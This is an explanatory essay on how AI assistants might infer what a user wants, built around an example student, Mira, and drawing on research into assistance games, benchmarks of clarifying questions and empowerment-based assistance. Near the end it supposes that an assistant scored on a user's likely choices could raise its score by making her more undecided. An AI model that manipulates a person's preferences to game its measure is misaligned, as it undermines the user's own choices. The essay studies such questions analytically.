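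A definite answer can be just as hard to interpret. In a thought experiment from AI safety research, an AI system asks someone what she really wants. She says money, and when asked, says she is sure. If she knows her own reward function, like the human in an assistance game, the system should make her rich. But she may have only partial models of what she wants, which give her clear preferences in familiar situations and little guidance elsewhere. In that case "money" is a simplification, and the system should keep asking questions, such as whether she would still want the money if she couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised her.

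Mira's assistant may have similar doubts about a plain yes or no. Suppose there is a chance s that she only sounds certain, in which case her answer carries no information but she will know the truth by spring. If she says yes, the assistant can safely hold the place, because taking it up is worth as much in spring as it is now. If she says no, holding the place is worth 4.75 if she only sounds certain and 3 if she means it. These are the same amounts as when the assistant might not hear from her before spring, so holding beats giving up the place only if s is above 4/7, or about 57%. The assistant can therefore act on her no unless she probably doesn't know what she wants. It doesn't need to be certain which situation she is in, but it does need some way to estimate s.

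### Why watching isn't enough

The assistant might hope to estimate s from Mira's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't even show what a person wants. They describe her by a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns her wishes into actions and includes all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation. An observer who knows π perfectly looks for pairs that satisfy

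p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every reward function, some planner fits. The proof takes one line, because the planner can produce π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose Mira turns down every rehearsal. She may want to stay at home and act on that. She may long to go but always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing in particular and turn them down regardless. An observer can't tell which explanation is right by watching her more, because the observer already knows everything she would do.

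Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that in any reasonable programming language, degenerate explanations like these three are among the simplest. Any sensible account of Mira's wishes and biases also has a rival of about the same length that reverses both. They concede that nobody has a settled definition of a "reasonable" language. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation can't supply them.

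Talking to Mira doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because what she says is also part of her behavior. "Yes, I'm sure" is evidence only if people who say it usually know. That assumption is reasonable for many questions, but it fails in the example about money.

The theorem also assumes that the person has a reward function. If she may not know it yet, or may not have one yet, her behavior has even more possible explanations. Someone who asks for the orchestra one Friday and the cinema the next may like variety, be comparing the two, or be changing her mind about what matters. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a person who puts her career before her relationships. Her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or yielding to social pressure. Economists have tried to filter out distorted preferences, for example by asking what someone would choose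 with full information, but Edelman and colleagues point out that deciding what counts as full information requires a further judgment. They want AI systems to represent why people value things, and acknowledge that work on this is still mostly theoretical.

### Inferring goals and biases together

An observer can make progress with fairly modest assumptions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) presents an assistant that starts without knowing the user's goals or biases and infers both while helping her. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has never seen her tackle this kind of problem before. It mainly gives advice, in the form "have you considered this?", which she is free to refuse.

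In their model, the user first picks the best action a that she can think of. She then switches to the assistant's suggestion a′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

where Q is how well she expects an action to turn out and β is how reliably she chooses the better of two actions. If she refuses a suggestion, the assistant shifts its beliefs toward goals that the suggestion wouldn't serve and toward biases that would make her overlook it.

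De Peuter and Kaski tested this on simulated users in two problems. In one, the user managed stock for a shop and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. In the other, the user planned a day trip from 100 possible sights, and about half of the users refused to consider any sight more than 500 meters from their current route. After 18 interactions, users with the advising assistant had significantly better day-trip plans than those with any of the rival systems, most of which learned the user's goals first and then took over. Versions of the assistant that assumed all users refused distant sights, or that none did, performed significantly worse after 11 interactions.

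| Help with managing stock | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| A system that watches the user, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advice, with goals and biases inferred together | 185.5 |
| A system that knows the user's goals and takes over | 187.6 |

These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because De Peuter and Kaski supplied the missing assumptions. They told the assistant which biases were possible and how the user responds to advice, and the simulated users behaved as those assumptions described. They mention later research showing that biases can make behavior more informative about goals, but that an observer with the wrong model of the biases may infer the goals badly.

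De Peuter and Kaski also assume that the user knows her reward function but can't describe it. If Mira turned down a rehearsal across town, their assistant could work out whether she disliked rehearsing or never considered anything far from home. It couldn't represent that she hadn't yet found out whether she liked rehearsing. They count limited knowledge as a possible bias, so their model could include her ignorance as another bias, but their biases stay fixed and her ignorance should shrink with each rehearsal. The assistive bandit experiments showed that a robot can do harm by assuming that a person who is still learning what she likes already knows.

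### Assistants that ask too little or too much

An assistant has to ask a question before it can interpret the answer, and most language models rarely ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. They then wrote two vaguer versions of each of 250 complete queries. The first hid what the user wanted done, and the second also removed details. "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" might become "Help me work on this article". None of the seven models tested asked a question about more than 11% of the vague queries, and larger models were not consistently better.

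They also tried to make one of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. The table shows how often it asked.

| Version of the model | Task hidden | Task and details hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| With a planning method that estimates uncertainty | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Trained on the value of each question | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

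The last column shows whether the model could distinguish queries that required a question from those that didn't. With only an instruction, it asked about complete queries almost as often as vague ones. The version in the bottom row learned from precomputed conversations in which Zhang and colleagues had scored each possible question by how much information it gained and how much it improved the final answer. That version could distinguish incomplete queries from complete ones.

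Agents that operate a phone have similar trouble. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested seven of them on 130 tasks that left out some information. Their greatest difficulty was recognizing what they could learn only from the user. Encouraging them to ask clarifying questions led them to ask too many.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors that support a user's control over her own life, using 500 simulated messages for each behavior. Another language model scored the replies by deducting points for faults. The average score for asking clarifying questions was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest, including GPT-5, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. Zhang and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4, a newer model from the same developer, and it asked clarifying questions on only 1.6% of the queries that hid the task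 and 10.8% of those that hid details too. The two tests use different measures, but the difference in their messages may matter more. Sturgeon and colleagues had a language model write messages that lacked something crucial, while Zhang and colleagues removed information from real ones, which may leave more room for a plausible guess. Neither test therefore gives a reliable estimate of how often an assistant would ask Mira a clarifying question.

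Another of the six behaviors was avoiding value manipulation. In these tests, the user states an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and faces a choice between that value and a conventional benefit such as money. A model scores well if it helps her act on her value rather than steering her toward the conventional benefit. The average score was 42.1%, the highest of the six. Meta's models averaged 56.2%, while Anthropic's averaged 25.1%, although they were the most supportive of users' agency overall.

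These tests reward an assistant for accepting what the user says she values. This is right if she means it, but in the example about money, the better system questioned the user's first answer. A model that questioned the palindrome lover in the same way might lose points even if it wasn't trying to change her mind. Sturgeon and colleagues chose values that are strange but clearly stated, so their tests can't show how a model treats someone who is still working out what she values. Each test is also a single message and reply, which is too short to reveal gradual influence.

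### Simulated users who already know

To test whether a model asks good questions, researchers usually have another language model play the user. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the simulated user has the complete query, reveals a missing piece when a question matches it, and otherwise deflects. The simulated user in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) has a fixed set of preferences and replies "Please proceed with your best judgment" to a question about anything else. The one in *IntentRL* (2026) answers from a list of intents, and the one in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) answers from a profile. If the profile doesn't cover a question, the experimenters record "No Preference".

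All these simulated users have fixed preferences that they already know, so the tests can measure how well an assistant resolves its own uncertainty, but not how well it helps users resolve theirs. "No Preference" could also be misleading, since a real person who can't answer a question may come to care a great deal about the matter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may emerge or change during a conversation and that their benchmark doesn't capture this.

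The choice of simulated user also affects what a model learns. According to *Beyond expert users* (2026), a simulated user who can answer everything rewards an assistant for bombarding her with questions at the start. The paper instead models a user who has formed preferences about only some features of what she is looking for.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who doesn't fully know what she wants. Her wishes form a tree from general to specific. She might know that she wants a poem about an animal and only later discover that she wants it to be about a pet, then about a cat. She can't ask for a cat until the assistant has shown her one or asked about one, or until enough near misses have narrowed the possibilities. The assistant gets a reward each time she discovers a new wish.

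Questions work less well with users who are unsure what they want. When Kim and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B to help users discover their wishes, it mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score for drawings fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B, given the same instruction, offered concrete options, and its score for creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training on the reward raised that score to 45.2%. The trained model alternated between offering several options and developing one of them.

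Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. With the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the unchanged model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Users also finished faster with the trained model, and some felt it had anticipated what they wanted.

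This simulated user has a fixed hidden preference that she doesn't know about, so the test can measure help with that kind of self-uncertainty but not with unformed values. Kim and colleagues say they model discovery, not construction, and that their assistant can only bring out wishes the user was already disposed toward. Discovery is also unusually easy in their model, since an explicit question about a cat is enough to make the user realize she wants one. Mira, by contrast, can't find out from a description whether six hours of daily rehearsal would suit her.

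*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes a simulated user that, unlike the other simulators tested, sometimes makes demands that weren't part of its original intent. This makes it more like a real person. But without a record of why a demand appeared, an experimenter can't tell whether the assistant helped the user discover it or created it.

### Signs and how they mislead

With a real user, the assistant has no hidden list to check, but it could ask the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this with 404 people, who chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They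 did so more often when each patient had several points in their favor.

Someone may change her answer because she hasn't yet found out what she wants, because she knows her values but finds the two options almost equal, or because she is tired. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were saving effort. Others kept using many features and changing their answers, perhaps because their preferences were still forming or because they thought hard about each case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right for a given person, even when researchers collect them over time.

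Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Mira has told the assistant to give up the place, and it thinks there is a one in three chance that she doesn't know what she wants. It asks her twice, a week apart, whether she would rather rehearse all day or teach part-time, and she changes her answer. Suppose also that people who don't know what they want change such answers 40% of the time, and people who do know change them 10% of the time. The chance that she doesn't know then rises to about 67%, which is above 57%, so the assistant should hold the place. But if people who know what they want change their answers 20% of the time, the chance rises only to 50%, and the assistant should do as she said. It would need to know how often people like Mira change their minds for no particular reason.

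Another sign is that the user's answer depends on how the assistant words the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that the ratings developers use to train language models may contain "non-attitudes", answers that people give without having an opinion. Such answers don't predict what people do, don't fit their related opinions and don't stay the same over time. Even sophisticated people may lack a stable opinion on a question they have never considered.

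But wording also affects people with firm values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Those people presumably know that they would rather live. The paper also argues that asking people for a preference helps to form it. If the assistant describes the school first as a chance to perform and then as years of practice, it may learn how easily Mira's answer changes, but it may also give her a view she didn't have before. Consistent answers don't prove that people know what they want either, since the students who priced a keyboard by their social security numbers still ranked related products sensibly.

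Mira may say that she needs time. This is the clearest sign that the assistant shouldn't act yet, but it doesn't show why she needs it. She may want to try a rehearsal, or she may have decided to refuse the place and dread telling her old teacher. She may also say no at once because she thinks the assistant expects an answer. How quickly she replies is little help. In the kidney study, slower people were slightly less consistent, but among people who often changed their answers, those whose whole way of deciding shifted between sessions answered faster than those whose way of deciding didn't.

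*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends letting people give partial or low-confidence answers, and presenting suggestions as provisional. Mira could then reply "probably not, but I'm unsure". The assistant could also ask what would settle the question for her. "A week of rehearsals" suggests she has something to find out, while "when I've told my teacher" suggests she already knows. These answers are more informative than another yes or no, and Keswani and colleagues want future studies to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. But people can misjudge their reasons. In their study, participants' accounts of how they had decided differed from the models that best fit their choices.

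None of these signs can reliably separate self-uncertainty from unformed values. In both situations, Mira honestly says today that she doesn't know, and there is a one in four chance that she will love music by spring. With other teachers and friends that winter, she should have reached much the same answer if she was discovering a fact about herself, but she might have reached a different one if her values were forming. Researchers could test this by assigning many students to teachers at random and seeing whether the teacher affected how many came to love music. But the assistant can't see how Mira's winter would have gone with different teachers and friends.

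### Helping without inferring preferences

Some researchers design assistants that don't need to make these distinctions. In 2020, Du and colleagues proposed that an assistant should preserve a person's influence over what happens instead of trying to infer what she wants. Two later papers on the idea are *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* by Vivek Myers and colleagues and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* by Evan Ellis and colleagues, both listed in *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an online overview of research in this area.

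The usual measure of such influence is empowerment, which Sturgeon and colleagues describe as the mutual information between someone's actions and the future state of her surroundings. This is how much her action reveals about what happens next:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is Mira's action in spring, S is what happens to the place, and H is uncertainty in bits. If the assistant has held the place, her action determines the result, and her influence can be up to one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely results. Her influence is zero if the assistant has already given the place up, because nothing she does can then affect it.

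An assistant that preserved Mira's influence would hold the place in all three situations, without needing the 0.25, the 10 or the 4. Unlike an assistant that maximized its own POWER, it would protect her options rather than its own.

Whether the assistant gains by changing what Mira wants depends on the measure it uses. If it measures the greatest influence Mira could have, it gains nothing by making her love music. If it measures the choices she will probably make, a one in four chance that she takes up the place gives her only 0.81 bits, and the assistant could raise its score by making her more undecided.

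The table compares holding the place on this principle with the best response to each situation. Its figures are calculated from Mira's example, not taken from the papers.

| Mira's situation | Hold until spring without asking | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| She knows what she wants | 4.75 | Ask today (5.5) |
| She is unsure and will know by spring | 4.75 | Hold (4.75) |
| She is unsure and will learn nothing by spring | 3 | Give up the place (4) |
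| Her values are unformed, judged by her present values | 2.875 | Give up the place (4) |
| Her values are unformed, judged by her later values | 4.75 | Hold (4.75) |

If Mira knows what she wants, the assistant loses 0.75 because it didn't ask her a question she could have answered in a minute. It loses more if she is unsure and learns nothing, because empowerment measures whether she can bring about either result, not whether she knows which to choose. An assistant could preserve her influence all winter without suggesting a rehearsal. It would also have a reason to hold a place she would certainly refuse, since refusing is still a choice.

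This approach makes more sense when it is hard to ask the user. An assistant that takes hundreds of small steps an hour for a user can't ask about each one, and a rule against taking away the user's control could prevent many mistakes. But a letter to a music school involves only one decision, so the assistant can ask Mira and keep the place open while it waits for her reply.
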